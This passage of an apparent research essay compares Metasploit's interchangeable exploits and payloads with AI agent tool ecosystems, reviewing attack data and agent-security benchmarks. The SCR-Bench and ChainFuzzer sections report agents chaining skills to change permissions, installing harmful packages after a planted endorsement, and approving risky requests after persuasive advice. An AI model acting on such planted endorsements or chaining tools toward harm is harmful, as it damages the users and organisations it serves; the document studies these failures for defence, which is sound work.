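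The other objection starts from the reason that Metasploit's interface was valuable, which is that fitting parts together by hand took skilled work. If each piece of connecting software costs c to write, a common standard for M applications and N services saves

c × (MN − M − N)

With ten applications and twenty services, the standard saves 170 connectors. That is 170 working days if each connector takes a day to write, but less than three hours if each takes a minute. As models get better at writing code, the work per connector, c, falls towards zero, and so does the saving. On this view, the size of a tool catalogue soon matters little, because a capable model with one general tool, such as the ability to run code, can write the connections and even the missing tools.

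Software developers have made this case from experience. Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, compares two popular MCP servers for controlling a web browser. They offer 21 and 26 tools, whose descriptions take up about 13,700 and 18,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads). Zechner replaced them with four short scripts and a 225-token description, and let the agent write code for everything else. When he needed a tool to read cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website, the model wrote it in less than a minute. He also points out that results from an MCP server normally pass through the model's text input before another tool can use them, whereas a program can send its output directly to the next program.

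Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, keeps the standard but proposes a server with a single tool that accepts program code. The programmer Simon Willison describes a similar plan from Anthropic, in which developers turn MCP tools into functions and the model writes a program that calls them. Health Samurai's *Coding Agent* reports that an agent Zechner wrote has about 1,000 lines of code and essentially one tool, the command line, yet performs about as well as commercial coding agents ten times its size.

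These developers were writing about productivity and are skilled enough to tell when an agent has gone wrong, but evidence from hacking supports the same conclusion. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that AI agents can chain together the different parts of a cyber operation, and gives examples of AI supplying those parts. In 2025 the company XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 new ones in a few months. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing. Metasploit always left finding flaws to human researchers, though this is a separate step from writing reliable exploits for them.

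Agents can also add to the catalogue. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that created tools during their work, packaged them in MCP's format and reused them in later tasks. In more than 76% of cases, agents built on leading models of the time made and reused tools with potential security weaknesses. The experiment studied accidental weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how useful such tools would be to someone who intends harm. But it shows that the number of tools an agent starts with may be a poor guide to the number it will have later.

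Spera's closure, the set of everything an agent can eventually reach, makes the objection precise. The installed tools are the starting set, and the model's ability determines which rules the agent can apply. Let c now stand for the ability to run code and x for a tool that converts files from one format to another. A capable model can write x, so it has the rule {c} → {x}. Since x is already in cl({c}), installing it adds nothing. A weaker model lacks the rule, so installing x does extend what the agent can reach. If the objection is right, stronger models make more of the catalogue redundant each year, and a count of tools becomes less informative.

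### Access that a model cannot write

Some tools provide more than code. A payroll tool comes with permission to change salaries, a banking tool with an account that has money in it, and a company search tool with documents that nobody outside the company has seen. Let k be the login for a payroll system and f an unauthorised payment. The rule {c, k} → {f} is a joint dependency, and a model cannot produce a valid login just by writing more code.

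In Zechner's own example, the model wrote the cookie tool in under a minute, but the access came from Zechner. The cookies were valuable because he was logged in to the websites. His startup script could copy his browser profile, logins included, so that the agent could act as him.

Criminals also treat access as something separate. In MalwareTech's account, an intruder who has taken over one machine often searches it for stored administrator credentials, because they give access to the rest of the network. The same article lists access to company networks among the services that criminals sell to each other, and there would be little demand for that service if good code were enough.

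This reply has a weakness, because a capable model may help an attacker get the missing login, for instance by writing a convincing phishing message or finding a flaw in the payroll system. In Spera's terms, the model may have another rule that leads to k. So access is only partly independent of the model's ability. Access matters most when somebody has already connected an agent to valuable accounts, because a dishonest employee who directs that agent doesn't have to break into anything.

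Some security specialists also doubt that the model deserves most of the attention. In *Mythos*, O'Connor and Roccia responded to the alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. They argued that people could already do this kind of hacking and should look at the workflow, meaning the order of steps and checks that someone has built around a model. A workflow is separate from the model and the list of tools, although a skill can store one and pass it on. If O'Connor and Roccia are right, a tested way of using ten tools could matter more than access to a thousand tools or a somewhat better model.

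### Where the views part

The objections and replies leave four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. What did modularity add in Metasploit's case? Metasploit made payloads interchangeable, and it also gave everyone free, reliable exploits. If the free exploits did most of the work, its history is a precedent for publishing attack tools and says little about combining them. HD Moore told TechTarget that nearly every recent exploit in Metasploit for programs such as browsers had first turned up in real attacks. If so, the framework was spreading those attacks to new users more than it was inventing them.

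2. Do AI tools interact to cause harm? The prediction needs an interaction effect, meaning more harm from tools used together than their separate rates of harm would predict. If most combinations merely offer another route to the same result, the effect should be small. To find out, researchers have to test the tools separately as well as together.

3. Do the tools or the model set the limit? If the model is the connector, a stronger model with the same few tools should gain a lot, while a longer list of tools should add little. If access is the limit, even a very strong model should gain sharply from one connection to a valuable account.

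4. Does a common interface favour attackers or defenders? Marcus Ranum of Tenable Network Security once believed that Metasploit simply increased risk. He later told TechTarget that attack tools and defences evolve together, because easier attacks press owners to strengthen their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that software for finding flaws automatically has outperformed humans for years, and that defenders made it a core part of their work even though attackers could download it as well. They also warn that schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended, so the balance may differ from one target to the next.

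## What Metasploit did to real attacks

If interchangeable exploits and payloads multiplied misuse, records of attacks on real networks should show some trace of it. Researchers have collected such records since the early 2000s, but mostly to answer other questions, such as how quickly attackers adopt a new exploit or which flaws a company should patch first. Nobody seems to have measured the contribution of interchangeable payloads alone. Most studies measure something broader, usually what happens when somebody publishes attack code, so that contribution has to be inferred.

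### Bursts of attacks around a module's release

In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) wanted to know how much of the internet's hostile traffic came from script kiddies. Network traffic doesn't directly show how skilled its sender is, so they looked for traces of Metasploit, a tool that people without any expertise could use.

The study's data came from honeypots, which are decoy machines with no legitimate users, so nearly all the traffic they receive is suspicious. The Leurré.com project had spent almost four years building a network of about 50 identical honeypot platforms in 30 countries. Each platform imitated three machines and recorded everything sent to or from them. The project then sorted the attacking addresses into clusters. Addresses in the same cluster had behaved very similarly towards a platform, probably because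 they were running the same tool. By the time of the study there were about 150,000 clusters.

The researchers attacked one of their own platforms in a laboratory to learn what Metasploit's traffic looked like. A script ran the framework's 132 exploits with every available payload against every combination of the three imitation machines, producing about 4,000 recordings. The researchers reduced each recording to a signature: the network ports contacted, the number of machines targeted and the number of packets sent to each. About 19,000 of the 150,000 clusters matched at least one signature.

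Most of those matches were probably false. One exploit matched 3,287 clusters, most likely because many unrelated attacks contacted the same port in a similar way. The researchers therefore used dates to filter the matches. They kept a cluster only if its busiest day fell within five days of the matching module's release and its activity was either new or unusually high at that time, which left 700 clusters.

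Attacks in these 700 clusters were concentrated between the day before a module's release and two days after it, and peaked the day after release. They came from about 70 countries. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected a slower pattern, in which a few people notice a new exploit, word spreads, more people try it, and the attacks tail off over days or weeks. They concluded that the bursts came from a limited number of well-organised people who watched for new releases and probably had networks of hijacked computers ready to try each exploit across the internet. Some of these people had the exploit before its official release.

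If the researchers were right, the fastest users of new modules were not the casual attackers of Corman's law. But their filter partly produced this result. It excluded from the 700 any cluster whose attacks grew slowly and peaked three weeks after the release, so unskilled users may be among the roughly 17,000 matching clusters that the researchers never attributed to Metasploit. The filter does not explain the whole result, because it would have allowed a cluster to peak on the second day and then decline over a month, and the combined curve shows no such decline. Chance cannot account for all 700 clusters either, because only about 140 of the 19,000 would peak in a given 11-day window if their busiest days were spread evenly across four years.

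The researchers also tried looser filters. Accepting a peak near any later release of the framework added about 1,300 clusters with a similar burst. These clusters are weaker support than their number suggests, because a peak could fall near any of up to seven later releases, so chance alone could account for more than 900 of the clusters, and because two modules produced the largest spikes. The last filter accepted clusters that first appeared within two days of a release, whenever they peaked. It added only 80 clusters, though their attacks also came in a burst.

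Even on the busiest day relative to a release, the three groups of clusters together had no more than about 500 attacking addresses. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier thought these were a small fraction of the attackers, since a platform with three addresses mostly catches those who are scanning large parts of the internet. That is reasonable, but it also means that the honeypot data were biased towards automated attackers and would almost never have included a beginner who aimed Metasploit at one particular company.

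The study is also limited as evidence about pairing exploits with payloads, because a simple honeypot imitates a service without really running it. An exploit therefore cannot succeed, and its payload never runs. The researchers could see that somebody had tried a new exploit but not what that person meant to do next.

### Flaws with published exploit code

Much larger datasets cover published exploit code in general. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a report from 2021, covers nearly 60,000 software flaws that entered the public catalogue between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. These figures give two rates of exploitation:

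- with published code: 1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20%
- without published code: (3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) = 2.4 ÷ 93.5 ≈ 2.6%

Attackers were nearly eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it was public. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much recorded attack activity and affected six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the difference in activity was nearly 30-fold.

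By the same figures, about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code (2.4 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 65%). The proportion looks similar in newer data. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) lists 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, of which 66 (31%) had a public exploit. Attackers who write or buy their own exploits evidently don't need to wait for a public one.

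The eightfold difference doesn't prove that publishing code causes attacks, because flaws in widely used software attract both researchers who write exploits and criminals who attack. Suppose publishing code has no effect on attacks. Of 10,000 flaws, 1,000 are in popular software, where half get published code and attackers exploit 30% whether or not code is published. The other 9,000 are in obscure software, where 2% get published code and attackers exploit 1% either way.

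| Invented example | Flaws | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular software, with code | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Popular software, without code | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Obscure software, with code | 180 | 2 | 1% |
| Obscure software, without code | 8,820 | 88 | 1% |
| All flaws with code | 680 | 152 | 22% |
| All flaws without code | 9,320 | 238 | 2.6% |

The last two rows come very close to the real rates, although code makes no difference in this example. The two rates therefore can't show whether code makes a difference in reality.

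The 15-fold difference in activity has the same problem, and it probably also reflects, in part, what security sensors can detect. Sensors mostly recognise attacks they already have a description of, and it is easier to write a description when the exploit is public. Some attacks that use private code may therefore go uncounted.

Timing gives somewhat better evidence. When exploit code was released before the vendor's patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch was released first. Defenders also acted later, not sooner, when the code came first. Owners took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, against 53 days for the others, and detection rules also arrived later. This supports a causal effect, although flaws whose code appears before a patch may differ in other ways, for example because the vendor is slow or criminals already have the exploit.

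Kenna commissioned the research and sold software that helps companies decide what to patch, so it had an interest in showing that published code is a useful warning. But the report describes the relationship between code and exploitation across vendors as "fairly loose" and includes exceptions such as Adobe, whose products had an unusually high rate of exploitation for the amount of public code.

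None of this measures the pairing of exploits with payloads, because the report counts any published exploit code, including proofs of concept that may only show that a flaw is real. An exploit with one fixed payload therefore counts the same as a Metasploit module that accepts a hundred.

### Whether the module or the attack came first

Garrity (2024), in *Weaponized Vulnerabilities Deserve a Seat at The Prioritization Table*, matched Metasploit's modules to a list of exploited flaws compiled by his employer, the security company VulnCheck. Only 26% of the modules corresponded to a flaw with evidence of real attacks. The share was 56% for flaws numbered from 2020 onwards and 19% for older ones. Garrity doesn't take this difference as a sign that attackers used to ignore Metasploit, because systematic collection of evidence began only recently and many older attacks are probably missing from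 the list.

Of the 665 modules that matched, 443 were available on or before the date of the evidence VulnCheck had indexed, and 222 came later. These figures don't necessarily contradict Moore's remark to TechTarget that nearly all the recent browser exploits in Metasploit had turned up in real attacks first, because he was talking about one kind of software at one time. Garrity's dates also record when evidence appeared, which can be long after the attack, so some of the 443 modules may have followed attacks that nobody had yet reported. Even where the module did come first, the attackers may have used something else.

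VulnCheck found a similar split when it included other attack tools. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2024* (2024) counts 92 flaws for which a ready-to-use exploit first appeared in the first half of 2024. Attackers exploited 50 of them, and for 29 of those 50, the ready-to-use exploit appeared before the first report of an attack.

Beardsley's *KEVology* starts from the attacks instead. Beardsley used to run the public list of flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows attackers have exploited. In January 2026, 464 of the list's 1,488 entries, about 31%, had at least one Metasploit module. He found that public exploits usually appeared before CISA listed the flaw, sometimes years before, and he thinks Corman's law still appears to hold.

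The order of events only weakly supports that view. CISA started its list in November 2021, so every module older than that came before the listing, even if criminals had been exploiting the flaw for a decade. CISA also lists only flaws that matter to the US government and have a realistic fix. Beardsley's analysis comes from runZero, a company that Moore founded after Metasploit, according to runZero's *Operationalizing CISA KEV for real world risk* (2026). runZero therefore has a reason to rate Metasploit's importance highly, though anyone can check the module count.

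Beardsley does show that Metasploit covers a substantial part of what attackers use and that its modules are dependable. Experts review the modules, whereas much of the exploit code now online is AI-generated and doesn't work. An attacker with a tested exploit doesn't have to sort through code that fails. That benefit comes from maintenance and would exist even if each exploit came with only one payload.

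Some attackers act before exploit code is public. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23% of the flaws the company tracked as exploited in the first half of 2026 were already under attack when they became public.

### What attackers run after breaking in

Payloads and other follow-on tools are harder to count than exploits, because much of their activity happens inside the victim's network. One approach is to look for their code in malware. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) maps the open-source attack tools that known hacking groups used. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes his method. Litvak's employer, the security company Intezer, checked 80 open-source projects against thousands of malware samples that other companies had attributed to particular groups. It added 29 script-based tools from published reports.

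The tools that groups reused most were libraries for loading code directly into memory and programs for controlling a computer remotely. Both are general-purpose, so attackers can use them after many kinds of break-in. Litvak found users at every level of skill. Some copied code without understanding it and left in text that gave them away, while more capable criminals adapted the code to their own tools. The most sophisticated groups, often working for governments, used public tools sparingly and for a purpose. One of them, Turla, had used Metasploit for two years in the first stage of its attacks. If the victim noticed, investigators would find only a tool that anyone could have downloaded.

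Turla could certainly have attacked its targets without Metasploit, so the benefit was anonymity. Litvak thinks criminals benefit mainly by avoiding development costs. Neither benefit depends on having many combinations of exploits and payloads. Litvak's map covers only groups that security companies had thought worth naming, which leaves out most of the casual attackers who would have gained the most from free tools.

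Another approach is to count control servers, the machines used to send commands to computers running a payload. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) has the newest figures. Among tools made for security testing, Metasploit had the second-highest number of detected control servers in 2025, with more than 10% of the total. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product whose leaked copies are often used by criminals, had more than half. Meterpreter, which the company counts separately, was also in the top twenty.

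That figure is a share, given without a count of servers. Recorded Future's last published count seems to be for 2020, when it found 1,122 Metasploit servers and 1,441 Cobalt Strike servers (Recorded Future, 2021). They were among more than 10,000 control servers of all kinds, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. The 2020 and 2025 shares can't show a trend because the 2020 share is of all control servers and the 2025 share is only of those for testing tools, and also because the company keeps adding new kinds of detection.

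A server count is a poor measure of harm because one server can control a single machine or a thousand. Recorded Future also believes most of the testing tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, so an unknown number of the Metasploit servers belonged to testers with permission.

Its mid-2026 report has better evidence of interchangeability in real attacks. In one campaign, which the company calls StrikeShark, attackers got in through 13 flaws, some dating back to 2016, in products from several vendors, and used the same six follow-on tools each time. A ransomware operation called Storm-1175 similarly exploited ten flaws and used one set of tools to steal passwords, move through the network, copy data out and encrypt files.

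StrikeShark had one procedure that could begin with any of 13 flaws, although its 13 flaws and six tools make 78 nominal pairs. The flaws gave the attackers more victims, and the tools did the same things to each. This reuse did not depend on Metasploit's module format, because someone who can run commands on a Windows machine can usually run the same programs there whichever flaw let them in. The operating system was in effect the common interface, so attackers would have had some of the benefits of interchangeable parts even if nobody had built a framework.

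### Exploit kits

Exploit kits come closer to testing separation itself, because criminals built a business on separating the break-in from what follows. Grier, Ballard and colleagues studied this market in *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012). A kit is a package of exploits for web browsers and their add-ons. When someone visits a malicious page, the kit identifies their software and picks a suitable exploit. If the exploit succeeds, it installs whatever program the kit's customer has supplied. Researchers call this a drive-by download, because the victim only has to visit the page.

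Criminals could buy some kits outright. A licence for one called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and started at $2,200 by the time of the study. The makers of Blackhole, the market leader, also rented out ready-made servers for between $50 an hour and $500 a month. The customer uploaded malware and brought visitors to the page, while Blackhole's makers handled the exploits, the hosting and the updates. Other services brought in the visitors too, so their customers just paid for infected computers.

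Grier and colleagues collected about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service, along with a public feed of addresses for two of the kits. These led to more than 10,000 distinct malicious programs. The researchers ran the programs in a sealed environment, grouped them by behaviour and checked the groups by hand. They found 32 families of malware with varied purposes, including stealing passwords, selling fake antivirus software and installing other criminals' programs for a fee.

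Blackhole accounted for 28% of the initial domains, which were mostly legitimate sites that criminals had broken into and used to send visitors towards an exploit. A kit called Incognito had 10%, and no other kit had more than 4%. For 49% of the domains, the trail led directly to a malicious program, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved. So although kits distributed many of the 32 families found in drive-by downloads, the study doesn't establish that they distributed all of them.

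The researchers also recorded which of nine kits delivered each of 17 popular malware families. Any kit could in principle install any customer's program, so there were 153 possible pairs, but only 23 (15%) appeared in the data. Blackhole delivered nine of the families, and the other eight kits accounted for the remaining 14 pairs. Grier and colleagues were surprised that 92% of the domains leading to Incognito delivered a single family, the password stealer SpyEye, even though the kit was on open sale.

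The data came from only a few months of 2012, so some of the missing pairs probably existed outside it. The pattern still fits the argument that attackers leave most of their alternatives unused. The 11 families that the researchers saw with any kit used about two each on average.

Separating exploits from payloads allowed a division of labour. Someone who knew how to make money from stolen passwords no longer had to understand browser flaws, and those who did could earn money without robbing anybody directly. One seller's work could support many unrelated crimes. This division of labour doesn't require all 153 pairs.

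It is still hard to say how much of the kits' success was due to separation. Blackhole's customers were also paying for working exploits, automatic selection of the right one and much routine labour. The domains that hosted exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, so somebody had to keep replacing them. There is also no comparison with a world in which criminals had to write their own exploits. The study describes the market in one spring, at least six years after the kits appeared.

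### The argument over publishing attack tools

The disagreement over whether Metasploit made anyone safer extends to published attack tools in general. According to Litvak, defenders tend to side with the critics. Supporters answer that public tools teach defenders how attacks work, keep authorised testers up to date and bring people into an understaffed profession. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that public tools help defenders mitigate newly discovered techniques.

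The researchers who measured attacks mostly sided with the critics. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier did not want secrecy, but thought that people who publish modules should know they are helping organised criminals. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that any public release might do the same. The evidence on release before a patch is much better, because the comparison of timing bears directly on that claim.

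These studies all counted attacks, but none counted attacks that companies avoided because a tester using Metasploit had found a flaw first. The balance of harm and benefit could look different if somebody measured both. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he lacked hard data on the benefits and remained undecided. He was more doubtful about full frameworks than about single techniques, because a framework supplies everything an attacker needs for the next break-in.

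Delaying publication of a flaw's details is a compromise that hinders defenders little. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute praise Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for giving organisations an extra 30 days to patch before it publishes full details. Testers get the same information a month later, by which time attackers can use it against fewer machines.

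### What modularity can take credit for

Published exploit code is the most likely cause of any increase in attacks. Attackers exploit flaws that have public exploit code far more often and on a larger scale than flaws that don't, and the attacks come earlier when the code is released before the patch. The size of the effect is unknown because the flaws that attract criminals also attract people who write exploit code.

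Automation probably explains much of these attacks' speed and reach. Metasploit's command-line version let users script attacks on large numbers of machines. It is hard to see how anyone could have produced the worldwide one-day bursts of the mid-2000s by hand. Exploit kits chose exploits automatically for every visitor. But automation's role is inferred from the pattern of the attacks, without comparing attackers who automated with those who didn't.

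Modularity made reuse easier. Criminals could attach their own malware to someone else's break-in, and groups such as StrikeShark could keep one set of tools while changing how they broke in. Modularity may also have led to more published exploits by saving Metasploit's developers work. If so, it was indirectly responsible for part of the effect of published code. There is no good evidence that attacks grew with the number of possible exploit-payload pairs, and the exploit-kit data suggest otherwise.

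Existing records might allow a partial test of whether new pairings of exploits and payloads lead to more attacks. Researchers usually study what happens when a new exploit comes out, but a new payload would be more informative. It becomes available for many old exploits on the day it is released, while the flaws they target stay as attractive as before. If attackers were waiting for better pairings, attacks on those flaws should rise soon afterwards, and many of those attacks should use the new payload. If attacks stay level, pairing adds little to the number of attacks.

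An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. If Metasploit's maintainers had a queue of modules for flaws that already had patches and public standalone exploits, they could publish the modules in random order, some with a single payload at first and others with the full list. Honeypots in a sealed network, realistic enough for payloads to run, would record the attacks. Random order would deal with the problem of attractive flaws, and because the exploit code was already public, its publication couldn't explain any difference.

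If weekly attacks per flaw averaged 100 with only the standalone exploit, 160 with a single-payload module and 170 with the full list of payloads, the framework's packaging would account for 60 more attacks and the choice of payload for ten. Researchers could isolate the effect of automation in the same way, by releasing some modules at first without support for scripted use against many machines. The experiment would give attackers nothing extra, because the maintainers would only delay modules or features they already planned to publish, but testers would have to wait for some of their tools.

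## Experiments on harm that appears when AI tools are combined

Researchers can test combinations of AI tools by giving an agent one part, then another, then both, and counting the harmful outcomes each time. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for Metasploit. For AI tools, SCR-Bench, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, comes closest. It has three tests, with skills as the parts. In the capability-flow test, one skill finds something that another can act on. In the trust-transfer test, one skill describes a package as trustworthy, and the agent can then install it. In the authorisation-confusion test, the agent reads background material or advice before it approves or rejects a risky request.

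The agents work in a sandbox, a closed environment with imitation files, services, schedules and logs, so an agent can change a permission or install a harmful package without affecting anything real. A trial counts as a success for the attack only if the harmful change appears in the sandbox. Calling a skill is not enough, and neither is describing a harmful action. In the capability-flow and authorisation-confusion tests, each agent attempts every case five times under each condition, and

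attack success rate = harmful outcomes ÷ (cases × attempts per case)

The capability-flow test has 150 cases, each attempted five times, which makes 750 attempts per model under each condition. Attempts at the same case tend to have the same outcome, so the 750 attempts are less informative than 750 different cases would be.

### Finding a target and acting on it

Each capability-flow case pairs a discovery skill, which can only read, with an execution skill, which can change something. The cases involve permissions, device control, network settings, scheduled jobs and imitation reports. For example, a discovery skill might list a system's accounts, and the execution skill might change an account's permissions.

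Xie and colleagues tested the agents under a control condition, with each skill alone, and with both together. When the agents had both skills, the researchers used two kinds of request. In the neutral request, they described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to link the skills. In the explicit request, they told the agent to use one skill to find a target and the other to act on it. Every model scored 0% in the control condition and with the discovery skill alone.

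| Model | Execution skill alone | Both, neutral request | Both, explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
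| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

The models behind the 33.6% average fell into two groups. With the neutral request, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.9%, while the other six averaged 49.5%. Adding the second skill did not increase harm for the two Claude models. A newer model was not always safer, since GPT-5.5 completed the harmful sequence about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4.

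The explicit request checked whether the sequence could work. DeepSeek-V4 completed it in 92.5% of attempts, so the cases were feasible, and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.7% probably reflects unwillingness more than any fault in the skills. Spelling out the two steps added only 2.3 percentage points on average. Most of the models that linked the skills when told to also linked them without being told.

The comparison with single skills is weaker than it looks because the scoring rule builds in part of the difference. An attempt succeeds only if the discovery skill finds a target and the execution skill changes something that affects that same target. An agent with only the discovery skill cannot change anything, so it should score zero however willing it is. An agent with only the execution skill has no discovered target to act on, so it should also score close to zero. The low single-skill rates confirm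 that the test cases require both skills, but they don't show that models are more careful when they have only one.

A fairer comparison would name the target in the request and give the agent only the execution skill. If the agent then caused harm in 30% of attempts, the discovery skill would have added less than four percentage points and mainly saved the user some searching. If it caused harm in only 2%, the combination would have led the agent to do something it normally avoids. The difference matters for deliberate misuse because a dishonest employee often already knows the target.

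Even without the single-skill rates, the 33.6% figure shows that many agents will carry an ordinary-sounding task through to a harmful result when both skills are available, at least in cases that researchers designed to be dangerous.

### Endorsements and background material

In the trust-transfer test, five models each had 401 chances to install a harmful package from a simulated skill market. In the control condition, the agent received only the installation request. In the other, a security or review skill had first produced an endorsement, such as a favourable audit result. The average rate of harmful installations rose from 1.10% in the control condition to 83.89% with the endorsement.

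Claude Opus 4.5 went from no harmful installations to 401 out of 401, although it had the lowest (best) score in the capability-flow test. GPT-5.4, which had also done well in that test, went from none to 387. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant but still made 101 harmful installations. A model's caution about linking two actions is therefore a poor predictor of its caution about a reassuring report.

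The parts in this test may not have been safe on their own. A review skill that vouches for a harmful package is either mistaken or dishonest, and a company that relied on it would have a problem whatever else it had installed. Many people would also install a program after their security department had cleared it. Xie and colleagues compare an endorsement with no endorsement, so the result doesn't show whether the same words from the user would have worked as well. If so, the cause would be the reassurance rather than the combination of skills.

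The authorisation-confusion test covers 118 decisions in areas such as finance, privacy, personnel and operational safety. Ten models approved 15.7% of the risky requests after reading unrelated material and 27.0% after reading background related to the decision. The change again varied widely between models. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 81.9%, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 approved slightly fewer requests after reading the related background.

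That increase does not come from combining skills, because the related background was only a task description, with nothing added by another skill. Two further conditions did involve another skill, which was advisory. In one it reported plain findings, and in the other it gave stronger advice that sounded like approval but was not formal authorisation. Only 52 of the cases met the researchers' stricter standard for the plain-findings condition, so they report its results separately for those cases.

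| What the agent read first | Risky approvals, 118 cases | Risky approvals, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| Related background, no other skill | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from another skill | not reported | 18.4% |
| Strong advice from another skill | 34.0% | 39.6% |

Plain findings raised approvals by less than four points over unrelated material, and Kimi-K2 accounts for most of that rise. Without it, the average rise is 1.6 points. Four of the ten models approved fewer risky requests with plain findings than with unrelated material. Plain findings also led to far fewer approvals than related background with no other skill involved. An extra skill in the chain was therefore not enough to mislead most of these agents, and the wording of its output mattered much more.

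### Passing on access and passing on trust

The capability-flow test roughly resembles Metasploit. The discovery skill works like a scanning module, and the execution skill depends on the target that the discovery skill supplies, much as a payload depends on the access that an exploit supplies.

In the trust-transfer test, the agent could have installed the harmful package in the control condition but almost never did. The endorsement changed the agent's judgment about whether to go ahead, without giving it any new tool or permission. The same is true of the authorisation-confusion test, where the agent could approve every request from the start.

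Metasploit has nothing like this because its parts do not judge anything, so an exploit cannot persuade a payload to run. If the exploit works and the payload fits, the processor carries out the instructions regardless of their source. Persuasion plays a part in real intrusions, but its target is a person outside the framework.

Spera's closure does not capture this kind of risk either, because it covers only what an agent can reach. If the review skill only writes reports, the endorsement does not change what the agent can reach. The closure would therefore be the same in both conditions, although Claude Opus 4.5 made no harmful installations in one and 401 in the other. Spera's framework could treat "the agent is convinced" as a further capability, but the rule for obtaining it would depend on the model and the wording of the report.

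A new Metasploit payload adds possible pairs only with the exploits that can carry it, but a skill whose reports an agent trusts could affect any later action the agent would otherwise hesitate to take. One such skill might therefore raise the risk from many tools at once. It might also lower that risk if the agent takes the skill's warnings as seriously as its endorsements.

A skill's endorsement helps a user who intends harm only if the agent gives it more weight than the user's own statements, because users can write their own reassurances without installing anything.

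### Vulnerabilities that need more than one tool

A second body of evidence comes from testing real agent applications for flaws. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) used fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program many varied inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of those vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

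That high share is to be expected from this type of attack, so it is not strong evidence that combining tools multiplies danger. Most of the attacks need one tool to bring in hostile material and another to do damage with it. For example, an agent might read a planted web page with one tool and then run a command with another. If no tool did both jobs, and no user could pass hostile input straight to a dangerous tool, the share would be 100%.

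Planted content triggered 140 of the vulnerabilities, and a malicious user's own input triggered the other 225. Across both groups, 63 vulnerabilities needed only one tool, so at least 162 of the 225 (72%) needed several.

The method of counting may explain much of the rest. The researchers found 199 tools that could perform a dangerous operation on input from elsewhere, and each vulnerability ends at one of them. With 365 vulnerabilities, some of these tools must appear more than once. Wu and colleagues give no rule for when two routes to the same dangerous tool count as one vulnerability or two. They tested 2,388 candidate chains, or 12 for each dangerous tool. If every dangerous tool had one direct route and 12 longer ones, all equally likely to work and all counted separately, 12 out of 13 vulnerabilities (92%) would involve several tools, which is higher than the real share.

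The same figures allow a rough estimate of how often each kind of route worked. It assumes one direct test for each dangerous tool:

- direct: 63 ÷ 199 ≈ 32%
- through other tools: 302 ÷ 2,388 ≈ 13%

On this estimate, a chain was less than half as likely to work as a direct attack, but there were 12 times as many chains to try, so more tools did create more routes of attack. The number of routes doesn't measure how much more harm was possible, because several may end in the same damage to the same application.

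*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the fuzzing result as an "almost 5 times higher incidence" of multi-tool vulnerabilities. The figure is the ratio of two totals, 302 to 63. Incidence is each total divided by the number of things tested, and on the estimate above it would be lower for the chains.

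In their own experiment, at Microsoft, they wrote 16 security policies for 32 tools and calculated which policies could apply together in one session. The stricter of two settings blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. The experiment involved no harmful outcomes, so these percentages show only what the rules forbid. The increase from pairs to triples also results from the design, since adding a tool to a chain can only make the combined policy stricter.

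### Combinations in public collections of skills

Experiments on designed cases cannot show how often dangerous combinations occur among published skills. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations in 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular code repositories on GitHub. Their scanner examined each skill alone and then as an addition to all the others. Three outside analysts reviewed the results and confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities in single skills and only two that needed a combination.

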